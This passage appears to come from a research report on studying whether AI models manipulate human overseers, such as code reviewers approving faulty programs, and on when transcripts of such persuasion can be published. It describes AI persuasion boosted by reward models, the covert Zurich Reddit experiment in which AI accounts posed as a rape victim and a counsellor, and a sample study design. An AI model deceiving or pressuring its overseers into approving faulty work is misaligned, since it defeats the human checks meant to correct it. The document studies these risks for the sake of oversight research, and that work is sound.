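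A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect. If the AI never made its case, or the planted errors were too obvious to miss, overseers would look resistant without having been properly tested. Reviewers and the research team can agree on checks for these problems at Stage 1, before anyone knows which result the checks will favour.

### Sensitive prompts, slow reviews and surprises

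A prompt that reliably makes an AI manipulative may be more dangerous than a transcript, because it is shorter and easier to reuse. The team can put such prompts in a sealed annex that only the editor and reviewers read. The public registration would still state how many prompts there are and what each is for, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the annex would expose any later change. Readers would then have to trust the reviewers about whether the comparison prompt was fair. Hackenburg et al. and Lin et al. published their prompts, so a team that wants to seal its own should have to explain why.

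Stage 1 review typically adds several months before data collection can begin. An ethics committee may insist on approving the same protocol, and then any change made for one body has to go back to the other. AI developers can replace a model in that time, and the two versions of GPT-4o that differed by about three points were less than eight months apart. Faster review would help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the journal *Royal Society Open Science* recruited a network of reviewers and aimed to finish the first round within seven days. Peer Community In Registered Reports reviews protocols independently of any journal, and Registered Reports Community Feedback's *PCI RR (Peer Community In Registered Reports)* gives it an average rating of 4.8 for speed. That rating comes from authors and reviewers who chose to respond and doesn't measure days, but it suggests that the format doesn't have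 to be slow.

The team can also register a rule for choosing the model, such as using the newest version available on the day the first overseer starts, so that the model can change after reviewers approve the method. Or it can use a model with downloadable weights, which it can keep indefinitely, although the strongest of these are some months behind the best commercial models.

A more basic difficulty is that no plan can specify things nobody has thought to look for, and these include some of the most worrying things an AI might do. The usual answer is to explore first, label the results as exploratory, and then register one hypothesis and test it on new people. The new test matters because exploratory findings may not hold up. Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, for example, gave little support to what their American transcripts had suggested about personalisation. Researchers can avoid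 recruiting new people by setting aside half of the transcripts unread, searching the other half for patterns, and testing only those patterns on the unread half. They can warn people about an alarming discovery before confirming it, as long as they say how they found it.

### A sample registration

The plan below is for a study of whether an AI whose goal is approval makes code reviewers approve more faulty programs. Each arm has 80 reviewers, who each judge 20 faulty programs. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions, this is equivalent to about 333 independent decisions per arm, a little more than the 290 needed to detect a rise in the approval rate from 20% to 30%.

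| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Reviewers approve more faulty programs when the AI's goal is to win approval than when the same AI presents the same programs without that goal. |
| Participants | 160 professional code reviewers, 80 per arm. A computer assigns them at random. |
| Task | Each person reviews 60 programs, 20 of them faulty, drawn from a pool of 100 faulty and 200 sound ones. Two outside engineers confirm every fault beforehand. |
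| Model | One exact version, with all settings listed. If the developer withdraws it, the study stops and the team reports the data it has. |
| Prompts | One per arm, in a sealed annex. The public version states the purpose and length of each. |
| Attempts | One conversation per program. The AI's first reply always goes to the reviewer, and refusals stay in the data. |
| Main outcome | Share of faulty programs approved. |
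| Other outcomes | Share of sound programs approved, and time per decision. Neither can replace the main outcome. |
| Main analysis | One two-sided test at the 5% level, allowing for differences between reviewers and between programs. |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 160 reviewers. Nobody compares the arms before then, though an independent monitor may stop the study to protect participants. |
| Exclusions | Only before random assignment. Everyone who judges at least one program counts. |
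| LLM judge | One exact version and prompt, used only for secondary questions. Two people who don't know the arm also label 300 replies chosen at random. |
| Quality check | If reviewers in the comparison arm approve over 60% of faulty programs, the task was too hard and a null result means nothing. |
| Interpretation | A 95% interval wholly above zero supports the hypothesis. One that includes zero but stays below 10 points rules out a rise of that size. Any other interval that includes zero is inconclusive. |
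| Changes | The team dates and explains each one, and labels every unplanned analysis as exploratory. |

The list of faulty programs should stay under embargo until the last reviewer has finished. Otherwise a conscientious participant could look up the study and find the answers.

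## How much harm could published transcripts do, and who should judge?

The embargo on the list of faulty programs has a natural end, but a team that withholds transcripts because they might teach manipulation usually sets no end date. Readers have to take the danger on trust. The best evidence suggests that publishing political conversations would add only a little to what persuaders can already do, unless the team also published how much each conversation changed someone's views. Nobody seems to have measured the danger from overseers' transcripts. The researchers and companies behind a study usually decide whether to publish its transcripts, and they may also have other reasons for withholding them.

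### Four different dangers

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm. Four of his categories fit persuasion transcripts, and they call for different precautions.

Someone might read the transcripts and learn how to persuade an overseer. Bostrom distinguishes a general idea from a detailed specification, and points out that people also learn by copying an example, a risk he calls a template hazard. Withholding the transcripts hides the details and the example but not the idea, because anyone who reads in a paper's abstract that an AI doubled the number of wrong approvals learns that it can be done.

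Someone might also use the conversations as training data, which makes them what Bostrom calls a data hazard. A model can learn from all of them, not just the few dozen a person could study. They could also end up in training data unintentionally, since developers train new models on text from the public internet.

The transcripts might reveal a particular organisation's weaknesses, such as a check that its staff tend to skip. Bostrom uses the term "enemy hazard" for information that strengthens an opponent. This may be the most serious of the four dangers, but it is the easiest to avoid. Researchers can invent an organisation for the study, or tell the real one what they found and give it time to fix the problem before they publish.

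Lastly, a study might draw attention to something that was already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and that experts shorten the search by discussing the most promising ones. Secrecy can also draw attention. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The AI-box game may be another example, because people might have lost interest in it years ago if they had been able to read the transcripts.

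Bostrom deliberately did not weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so a transcript can fit one of his categories and still be worth publishing.

### Training models on conversations that worked

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues did roughly what someone misusing published transcripts might do. They had each participant's ratings from before and after the conversations in their first experiment, and they used those conversations in two ways to make AI models more persuasive.

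One way was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers left out conversations with the least persuasive models. For the rest, they predicted each person's final rating from the starting rating, the issue and personal details, and kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They trained a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, on 9,270 of these dialogues. The models became 0.26 percentage points more persuasive, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the training may have added nothing and very probably added less than a point. It also made the models' claims about five points more accurate.

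The other method used a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. The researchers made it by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, cut off at various points, to predict how persuasive each would turn out to be. In new conversations, the reward model chose the highest-scoring of 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.32 points to the Llama models' starting effect of 7.3, an increase of almost a third. Commercial models started at 9.8 and gained only 0.63 points. They showed no detectable gain in one experiment and gained 0.80 points in the next.

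A simple model of choosing the best of *k* replies helps to explain the difference. If the replies' true persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and its correlation with the reward model's scores is *r*, the expected gain at each turn is

$$\text{gain} = r\,\sigma\,E_k$$

where $E_k$ is the average height of the largest of *k* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 replies, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Writing eight times as many candidates therefore adds only about half as much again to the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their candidate replies were more alike, which means a smaller *σ*. Published transcripts would mainly help a manipulator to raise *r*, and for that he needs to know which conversations worked.

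This suggests that much of the hazard comes from the outcome data. Both methods used it, but fine-tuning used it only to choose examples, while the reward model could also learn from conversations that failed. Choosing the biggest successes is crude because people's ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the AI, so the top quarter will include many people whose ratings would have shifted anyway. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the reward model had six times as many conversations to learn from and used far more computing power for every reply.

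Removing the outcomes before publication would help only if nobody could match them to the transcripts again. If the transcripts and the row-level data use the same participant numbers, anyone can join the two files. Giving each file its own random numbers prevents that, although some transcripts will still reveal the outcome because participants say in the conversation that they have changed their minds. Separate numbers also prevent outsiders from checking any claim about which replies worked, so a sceptic has good reason to want the joined file, even though it is the most hazardous one.

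### Why overseers' transcripts might be different

A single study the size of the code-reviewer study in the sample registration looks like poor training material. Its persuasive arm would produce 1,600 conversations in which the AI argues for a wrong proposal. That is about 3% of the number used to train the reward model, and each conversation ends in a yes or no instead of a rating from 0 to 100. If reviewers approved 30% of the faulty programs, there would be 480 successes to imitate, but at the comparison arm's rate of 20%, about 320 of those approvals would have happened without the persuasive goal.

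There are also reasons to expect more harm from transcripts of an AI winning over professional reviewers. The internet is full of political argument, so a model has already seen most of what the dialogues on British policy could teach it. Few public records show an AI persuading professional reviewers, so each one might teach more. The outcome is also harder to remove from the transcript, because an overseer may state it by typing "fine, approved." One success could do far more harm too, because a persuaded overseer may approve a bad change to a hospital's software, while a voter who moves three points on a scale has usually not done anything yet.

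These reasons point in opposite directions, so treating the political result as an estimate for overseers would be rash. The result does show that such a danger can be measured.

### A ranking of materials

The term "the transcripts" covers material too varied for a single decision about release. The table lists the material from least to most hazardous, as far as we can judge from the evidence on political persuasion.

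| Material | What a manipulator gains | What a checker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | Knowledge that it can be done | Very little |
| One row per decision, with no text | Knowledge of which conditions worked | The means to rerun the analysis |
| Transcripts in which the AI had no persuasive goal | Some ordinary explanations | Evidence that the comparison was fair |
| A random sample of persuasive transcripts, without outcomes | A few examples to copy | An estimate of how often the AI manipulated or lied |
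| All persuasive transcripts, without outcomes | Enough text to train a model by imitation | A better estimate, including of rare behaviour |
| The most effective prompts | A method ready for use | Evidence of what the researchers asked the AI to do |
| All transcripts with outcomes | Training data for a reward model | The means to test which replies worked |
| The same, with personal traits | Some help in targeting people | The means to test who is most persuadable |

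The prompts rank high because, in the 2025 experiments, telling a model to concentrate on facts increased its persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did for Llama models, and over three times as much as the reward model did for commercial ones. Personal traits rank as a small addition because adapting arguments to the individual hardly made them more persuasive. In political studies, the last step in the table mostly increases the risk to participants' privacy.

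A transcript with even one detail that reveals a real organisation's weak point belongs at the bottom of the table, whatever else the team has removed.

### What a capable model can already write

The decision should depend on marginal harm, meaning what people could do with the transcripts that they couldn't do without them. For political persuasion, that harm looks small. A one-line instruction was already effective in 2025, and a more effective one, which focuses on facts, is public. So is one that tells the model to make up evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite privacy rather than danger as their reason for withholding transcripts. Citing danger would be odd, since they printed the instructions that produced the most persuasive conversations.

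A manipulator might also do better by waiting for model updates. Less than eight months of ordinary updates to GPT-4o added about five times as much persuasiveness as the reward model added to commercial models.

A capable model could write a hundred attempts to win over a code reviewer in a few minutes, but it couldn't supply evidence of which ones would work on a real reviewer. A commercial model might also refuse to write them. Transcripts of overseers add a record of real people's replies and decisions, so a team that wants to know the marginal harm of publishing them should examine those replies and decisions, not how persuasive the AI's prose sounds.

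Arguments from marginal harm can miss harm that builds up across releases. If each team compares its transcripts only with what is already public, the twentieth release can look as harmless as the first, even if all twenty together would train a good reward model. Teams working on overseers should therefore count each other's data as well as their own.

### What people learn from reading them

The DebunkBot transcripts are public, with personal information redacted, and Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read them closely for *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. The transcripts show how people resisted, which the average fall in belief does not. Some participants just said they hadn't changed their minds. Others treated the chatbot as a gullible person who believed whatever officials said, or assumed that liberals had programmed it. One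 participant wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses."

Wardle and colleagues worry that such participants may have left with stronger beliefs or a lasting distrust of chatbots. Row-level data could show whose belief rose, but not why. The quotations don't show how common each reaction was, so they are more a source of hypotheses than a result.

The transcripts also showed what participants experienced, which no one could have learned from the prompt alone. DebunkBot wrote 1.4 million words from one short prompt. Wardle and colleagues found that it often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, although the prompt never mentioned them.

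Transcripts can help both manipulators and defenders. Wardle and colleagues suggest that knowing why people resist persuasion could help persuaders reduce that resistance, or help strengthen it in people who need it, such as older people whom scammers target. Similarly, a reward model trained to pick the most persuasive reply could instead be used to warn an overseer that a conversation resembles others that ended badly. But defenders can sign an agreement and work under supervision, which manipulators probably won't do, so the benefits to defenders are a better argument for giving them access than for publishing everything.

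Publication also doesn't guarantee readers. Wardle and colleagues found no other qualitative study, by human readers, of the transcripts from any such experiment.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, biologists had to decide who should judge whether research was safe to publish, with far more at stake. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in humans. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, had to consider whether the journals could safely publish them.

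The board's members argued for more than five weeks, in hundreds of emails, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In November they advised the journals to print the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials, a kind of restriction the board had never recommended before. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, said that publication could not be undone.

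The compromise failed because nobody had a way to carry it out. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out a quick system for sharing the details selectively. Restriction could also have endangered an international agreement to share flu viruses. By March 2012 the board had to recommend publishing everything or nothing. Its members had also learned that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, and both scientists had revised their papers. The members present voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision.

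NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) set a demanding test for secrecy. The board supported unrestricted publication unless others could directly misuse the information to cause a significant and near-term danger, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. Twelve members thought Fouchier's revised paper would not enable such misuse, while six thought it would, immediately and directly. The members disagreed even with a clear test, but the board published the vote and both sides' reasons, so outsiders could see where they disagreed.

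Persuasion transcripts are much less hazardous than instructions for altering a virus. A set of political dialogues that made models 0.26 points more persuasive would easily pass the board's test for publication. The case is more useful as a lesson about timing, because the board saw the research only when the papers were ready for print, "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute", as one member, David Relman, put it. A registered report avoids that delay, and its reviewers can ask the team to arrange supervised access in advance. All NSABB members, including the six who lost the vote, agreed that science badly needed such a system.

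The board was not fully independent either. The NIH had funded the flu research, managed the board and paid for some of its members' own work. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that the thought of going against their funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous". Osterholm complained that the speakers at the March meeting had been chosen to favour publication, but the board's director at the NIH disputed this.

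### Who gains from secrecy

In the flu case, the suspected pressure was to publish, but an AI company with an embarrassing result has an incentive not to. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* compares AI developers with tobacco, drug and chemical companies, and describes four ways to hide risks. A company can influence what researchers study, control who sees the results, cast doubt on the evidence, or avoid acknowledging the risk.

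A claim of hazard gives a company a respectable reason to control who sees its results, and to withhold the transcripts that might refute the claim. Ezell and Bucknall argue from the history of other industries, which shows that companies have an incentive to make such claims but not that any AI developer has invented a hazard. Organisations that warn about AI can also benefit from secrecy, because calling a result "too dangerous to publish" makes it sound impressive. The AI-box game is famous partly for this reason.

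Handing the decision to a government agency doesn't remove the problem. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days testing the safeguards of several AI systems for a programme of the US standards agency NIST, and found 139 new ways around them. NIST never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that the reason was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The sources were anonymous and NIST declined to comment. Because NIST gave no reason for withholding the report, outsiders can't be sure whether it did so for political reasons or to keep the methods from people who would misuse them.

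The European Union has made some progress towards letting an outsider compare the full account with the public one. The safety chapter of its Code of Practice requires developers of general-purpose AI to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the chapter's lead drafters on a website run by the Future of Life Institute.

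Developers who sign the chapter published by the European Commission (2025) promise to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They may redact the report only where national security law requires, and they must justify the absence of any independent evaluator. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of the evaluations and their results, which developers must keep for at least ten years. Developers publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

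An official with both versions could ask whether a developer removed a finding because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. But an official who has only the developer's description of an evaluation cannot check whether an LLM judge labelled the replies correctly. Developers might also withhold many unfavourable findings as "sensitive commercial information". The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the Code's mention of harmful manipulation but called its treatment of the risks to democracy too vague. Vague duties leave developers more freedom to choose which kinds of manipulation to look for.

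### Tests for a claim of hazard

A team that wants to withhold transcripts should have to name the specific danger, since almost any text could be misused. If the transcripts would expose an organisation, the team may be able to remove the identifying details. If they could be used to train a reward model, the team can separate them from the outcomes. Naming the danger reveals nothing beyond what the published result already reveals.

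The team should also show that the transcripts would add something, which it can do without recruiting more people. It splits the persuasive conversations into ten parts, trains a model on nine, and tests whether the model can predict from the AI's messages which conversations in the tenth ended in a wrong approval. It repeats this until each part has been used as the test. Each reviewer's conversations should all stay in the same part, because otherwise the model might just learn to recognise lenient reviewers. The team should also compare predictions between conversations about the same program, since some faults are harder to spot than others. If the model does no better than chance, *r* is probably close to zero, and a reward model trained on these conversations would be of little use. With only 1,600 conversations, the test could miss a weak signal, and it can't rule out that a human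 reader would learn something. It would still be better evidence than the team's impression that the transcripts look dangerous.

The team should withhold as little as possible. Danger in the persuasive arm's transcripts doesn't justify withholding the comparison arm's, and a random sample of fifty conversations may not pose the same danger as the full set.

The team should set the rule for release before it has results, and the rule should be the same whichever way they turn out. A company that would publish transcripts of overseers standing firm, but call them hazardous when overseers give in, isn't really applying a rule about hazards. Critics could fairly object that transcripts of successful persuasion are more useful to a manipulator than transcripts of failure. The team can meet this objection by basing the rule on the prediction test or the type of material rather than the headline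 result.

Someone with no stake in the result should then apply the rule. Wardle and colleagues call for an independent advisory board on a related question, whether researchers should try to persuade people about a given topic at all. A panel on hazards could be small, with perhaps a security specialist, a persuasion researcher and someone from an organisation that depends on overseers, as long as the developer neither chooses nor directly pays its members. The panel should read the transcripts and publish its vote with the reasons on both sides, as the NSABB did.

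Finally, a restriction based on hazard should expire after two years unless the panel renews it, because a conversation that would teach manipulators something this year may by then be less effective than what any model can write. The participants' privacy might still be a reason to keep the transcripts closed.

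## What do consent and privacy allow researchers to share?

A transcript may still embarrass the participant even if manipulators can no longer learn anything from it. Researchers can usually share the numerical results of a persuasion study, and often the AI's half of each conversation, if the participants agreed beforehand. The participants' half is much harder to share safely, particularly when they are overseers whose manager may want to identify who approved a faulty program.

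### Why conversations give people away

A transcript can identify a participant more easily than a rating can. Thousands of people might give a rating of 70 out of 100, but in conversation people volunteer details that nobody asked for. A woman arguing about hospital waiting times might mention her daughter's operation, the town and the month, and deleting her name doesn't remove those details. Her spelling and favourite phrases can also link the transcript to something she has written under her own name. Overseers are at particular risk of being identified this way, because their colleagues may have years of their emails to compare.

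Data are anonymous if nobody can realistically trace them to a person. They are pseudonymous if the researchers have replaced names with codes and somebody holds the key. De-identified data lack direct identifiers such as names and addresses, but someone might still recognise the person.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts anonymous data but covers pseudonymous data held by anyone who can get the key linking pseudonyms to participants. "De-identified" is not a separate legal category under the GDPR, so a de-identified transcript is still personal data if someone could identify the participant by means they are reasonably likely to use. The regulation gives extra protection to data about political opinions, religious beliefs and health, which often come up in persuasion studies.

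In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data are not automatically personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The ruling makes it easier to give an outside checker a spreadsheet without the key, but it helps less with transcripts, because the text itself may identify the person.

### Forty overseers

Suppose all 40 employees who oversee a company's AI take part in a study. The researchers remove the names but publish each person's role, seniority and site.

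| Role and seniority | London | Dublin | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer, junior | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Code reviewer, senior | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Code reviewer, lead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment approver, junior | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Payment approver, senior | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment approver, lead | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten of the 40 people have a description that fits no one else, so anyone with a staff list can find their records. Six more each share a description with only one colleague, who can recognise their own record and work out whose the other one is.

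Removing the site leaves groups of 14, 9, 3, 7, 4 and 3, so everybody shares a description with at least two others. Privacy researchers call this *k*-anonymity, with *k* = 3. This doesn't protect the three lead code reviewers if they all approved the same faulty program, because then anyone who knows a lead reviewer knows what she did. And if the researchers also release the transcripts, one remark about a tram strike in Warsaw reveals the site.

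A manager can therefore use a spreadsheet of approvals to work out whose judgement failed. Researchers can publish one row per decision without the role, seniority or site, and show those columns only to approved checkers. Better still, they can recruit a few people from each of many companies and never name the companies.

### The Zurich experiment

On Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to reply to these posts without the posters' or moderators' knowledge.

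In an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team described randomly assigning each post a reply from one of three AIs. The generic AI saw only the post. The personalised AI also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third AI was trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, an LLM judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers reported that one of them had reviewed every comment for harmful content.

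Despite that review, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, the forum's moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the profiling model's instructions also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

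The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave non-binding advice that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher started the experiment only after leaving in September 2024 (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

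According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments that the ethics committee had authorised to personalised and fine-tuned ones, without consulting the committee again. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* found that the team's later account of how it protected privacy did not fully match its preregistration, which included instructions to use personal information to make arguments more persuasive.

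### What anyone can check about it

The team replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that were not later deleted. Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 2.7% for human replies. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, therefore made no detectable difference.

Dropping the 583 deleted posts, 55% of the total, can't account for the whole gap between the AI's success rate and the human one. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI won roughly 70 deltas on the remaining posts. Even if it had won none on the deleted posts, its rate would have been about 6.6%, more than twice the human rate. The comparison with humans is a bigger worry, because nobody assigned posts at random to people or AI. People choose what to answer, and the human average includes careless replies. The researchers partly addressed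 this by comparing the AI with individual users, and ranked the personalised version above 98% of the forum's experts.

Outsiders can't test any of this properly. The Decoder reported 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, and it isn't obvious how to reconcile that with the draft's rates. They may differ because the researchers wrote the draft while the experiment was still running, or because their accounts commented more than once in some threads, but nobody outside the team can check.

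Outsiders can read much of what the AI wrote. Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. An LLM judge classified 43% as including a first-person claim to an identity or experience, so claims like those in the moderators' examples were not rare. But the archive doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment, so outsiders can't use it to confirm the success rates.

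Jaidka and Ahmed did not need ethics approval, on the grounds that the comments came from machines and contained no identifiable information about people. That is mostly reasonable, but the AI was replying to real users in public threads, and searching for a phrase might lead back to one of them. People may also object to research on public posts even when it has approval. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that its authors retracted because it distressed the online community they studied.

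### Whether secrecy was necessary, and what followed

The researchers told the moderators in March 2025 that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the usual conditions for doing research without consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must then tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a study in a school needs the school's. Posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk, though Hurst admitted that a committee might not have foreseen it.

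The claim that no other method would work looks weaker now. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. They had given their views beforehand, so they presumably knew they were in a study, if not what it was about. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The experiment shows that researchers can study covert persuasion without intruding on a forum, though its small effect doesn't refute the Zurich result, since people on r/changemyview ask for counterarguments.

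The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April 2025 and asked the university to prevent publication, arguing that a published paper would encourage others to run similar experiments. The ethics committee replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologised. In 2025 the university was investigating internally, while Zurich's data protection commissioner had not yet opened a formal investigation. Neither seems to have announced an outcome since.

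The researchers closed public access to their draft, but *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* links to a copy that Retraction Watch had saved. Readers can therefore still find the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans, but not the data needed to check it. Withholding the paper may deter other researchers, but it doesn't correct the public record. The team could have destroyed the profiles, which it should never have made, and still let an independent checker test the success rates using only the condition labels, deletions and deltas.

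### The corrected DebunkBot files

Before taking part in the DebunkBot study, people saw a screen explaining that Costello and colleagues would remove potentially identifying information and could then share the data with other researchers and through online repositories. The participants had therefore already agreed to a public release when the team had to replace its faulty dataset in September 2026.

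The corrected files contain no free text, dates or locations. The main file has one row per participant and 54 variables, enough to rerun the central comparison. Codes replace the survey's identifiers. The researchers made the codes with a secret string called a salt, and they withhold both the salt and the list matching codes to identifiers. Without the salt, someone who had the original identifiers could not find the matching codes just by running the identifiers through the same formula.

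The files give only totals for the AI's persuasion strategies, broken down by study, strategy, round and rating. These show how common a strategy was, but not whether it was more common in the conversations that changed people's minds. The ratings of individual conversations are in a separate public archive, which a determined checker can use to investigate further. Costello and colleagues call the corrected data "deidentified, not anonymous", because an unusual combination of answers might still point to someone.

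The original 2024 release, more than 200 times as large, remains in the repository's public history. New codes may not fully separate the two versions, since anyone with both could probably match many rows by their belief ratings. Deleting the old version now would not recall the copies people have already downloaded, which the licence lets them share. Researchers who are unsure how much to release should start with less, because they can add more later.

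### What each safeguard costs a checker

| Safeguard | What it hides | What a checker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Names, places and events | Whether the AI exploited those details |
| Paraphrase | Writing style as well | The exact words |
| AI's half only | Everything the participant wrote | What the AI was replying to |
| Synthetic dialogues | The real conversations | All evidence of what happened |
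| Aggregate counts | Individual people, unless groups are small | The link between a conversation and its outcome |

Redaction damages transcripts the least, but it misses some identifying details. The study in the sample registration would produce 9,600 conversations. If each contained one identifying detail and the software caught 99% of them, 96 would remain. Replacing each detail with a consistent label, such as "employer" or "child", preserves more of the meaning than blacking it out.

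Paraphrasing the AI's words is a poor choice because whether a reply contains a false promise can depend on a single "will" or "might". A language model that paraphrases the reply may remove manipulation or add it. Paraphrasing only the participant's words does less harm to the evidence.

Many checks require only the AI's half of the conversation. An outsider can use it to test factual claims and look for false urgency, as Jaidka and Ahmed did with identities. The team would still have to redact it, because chatbots repeat what people tell them.

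Synthetic dialogues, which a model writes to resemble the real ones, are useful for testing whether the analysis code runs but not for finding out whether the original AI lied. Totals are fairly safe to share but not very informative, and they can still expose someone. If a table shows 112 wrong approvals by 39 employees and a later version shows 127 by 40, readers can work out that the extra employee made 15.

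### When the boss is interested

Volunteers from a recruitment website can leave a study by closing the browser, but employees may worry about how refusing to take part would look. For this reason, European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data. The employer also has an interest in the result if it chose the AI.

Outside researchers should therefore recruit the participants, pay them directly and keep the list of who took part. The employer should agree in writing not to ask for individual results or use them in appraisals. It can still learn the overall rate of wrong approvals.

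The researchers will have to conceal which programs are faulty, or they cannot test the reviewers. Withholding a fact from people who have agreed to take part is much easier to defend than concealing the study itself. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent but did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the researchers told all participants this at the end, along with the correct answers to the quiz.

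An overseer study can't reveal everything on the day, because the list of faulty programs is under embargo. The team can tell participants that day that some faults were planted and that the AI may have been misleading, then send the list once the embargo ends. Debriefing matters because someone who leaves believing a wrong argument about security might act on it at work.

Letting people withdraw after that explanation is fair, but it can bias the result. Suppose 80 reviewers in the persuasive arm approve 30% of faulty programs, and the eight who were fooled most often, approving 60%, withdraw out of embarrassment. The rate among the rest is 26.7%, so if the comparison arm's rate is 20%, the measured effect shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.7. The team should let people withdraw their conversations from sharing without withdrawing their decisions from the analysis, and report how many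 in each arm withdrew either one.

### Consent that lets a checker in

The DebunkBot consent screen required researchers to remove potentially identifying information before sharing anything outside the team. This worked well for spreadsheets, but it would prevent an outside checker from reading an unredacted conversation, even under supervision in a secure data room. Many consent forms are stricter and allow only the research team to see the answers. Researchers who later need an outside checker must then go back to each participant for permission.

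A form for overseers could instead read:

> You will discuss a series of programs with an AI, which may try to mislead you. We will not explain everything about it until the study ends. We will publish your decisions without your name, job or workplace. Researchers outside our team may read your full conversations, under supervision, to check our results. They may not take copies and must agree not to identify you. Someone who knows you might still recognise what you wrote. We will not give your conversations to your employer. You can refuse to let outside researchers read them and still take part, and you can change your mind until 30 days after we send you the full explanation.

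Before assigning participants to study arms, the team should ask them whether outside readers may see their transcripts, so that their first answer can't depend on how the conversations went. The team should also tell checkers how many people refused. If a third did, even a random sample of the remaining transcripts might miss the conversations that people were least willing to show.

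## How can outsiders check transcripts that are not published?

Even if participants agree to let outsiders read their conversations, somebody has to run a place where outsiders can read them. Archives of genetic, health and government records have run such places for years. Their methods let an outsider read a sample of the transcripts, rerun the analysis, and confirm that nobody has edited the files since a certain date. Confirming that the files were genuine and complete to begin with is much harder, and depends on arrangements the team has to make before the first participant arrives.

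### How a controlled-access repository works

Controlled access means sharing data only with approved people, for approved purposes, under supervision. Many archives plan it around the Five Safes, a framework from Britain's Office for National Statistics. They consider whether the project is a proper use of the data, whether the users will follow the rules, whether the setting would let anyone copy the files, what the data could reveal by themselves, and whether published outputs could identify someone. An archive can relax one safeguard if it tightens another, for instance by showing more revealing data in a room with stricter controls.

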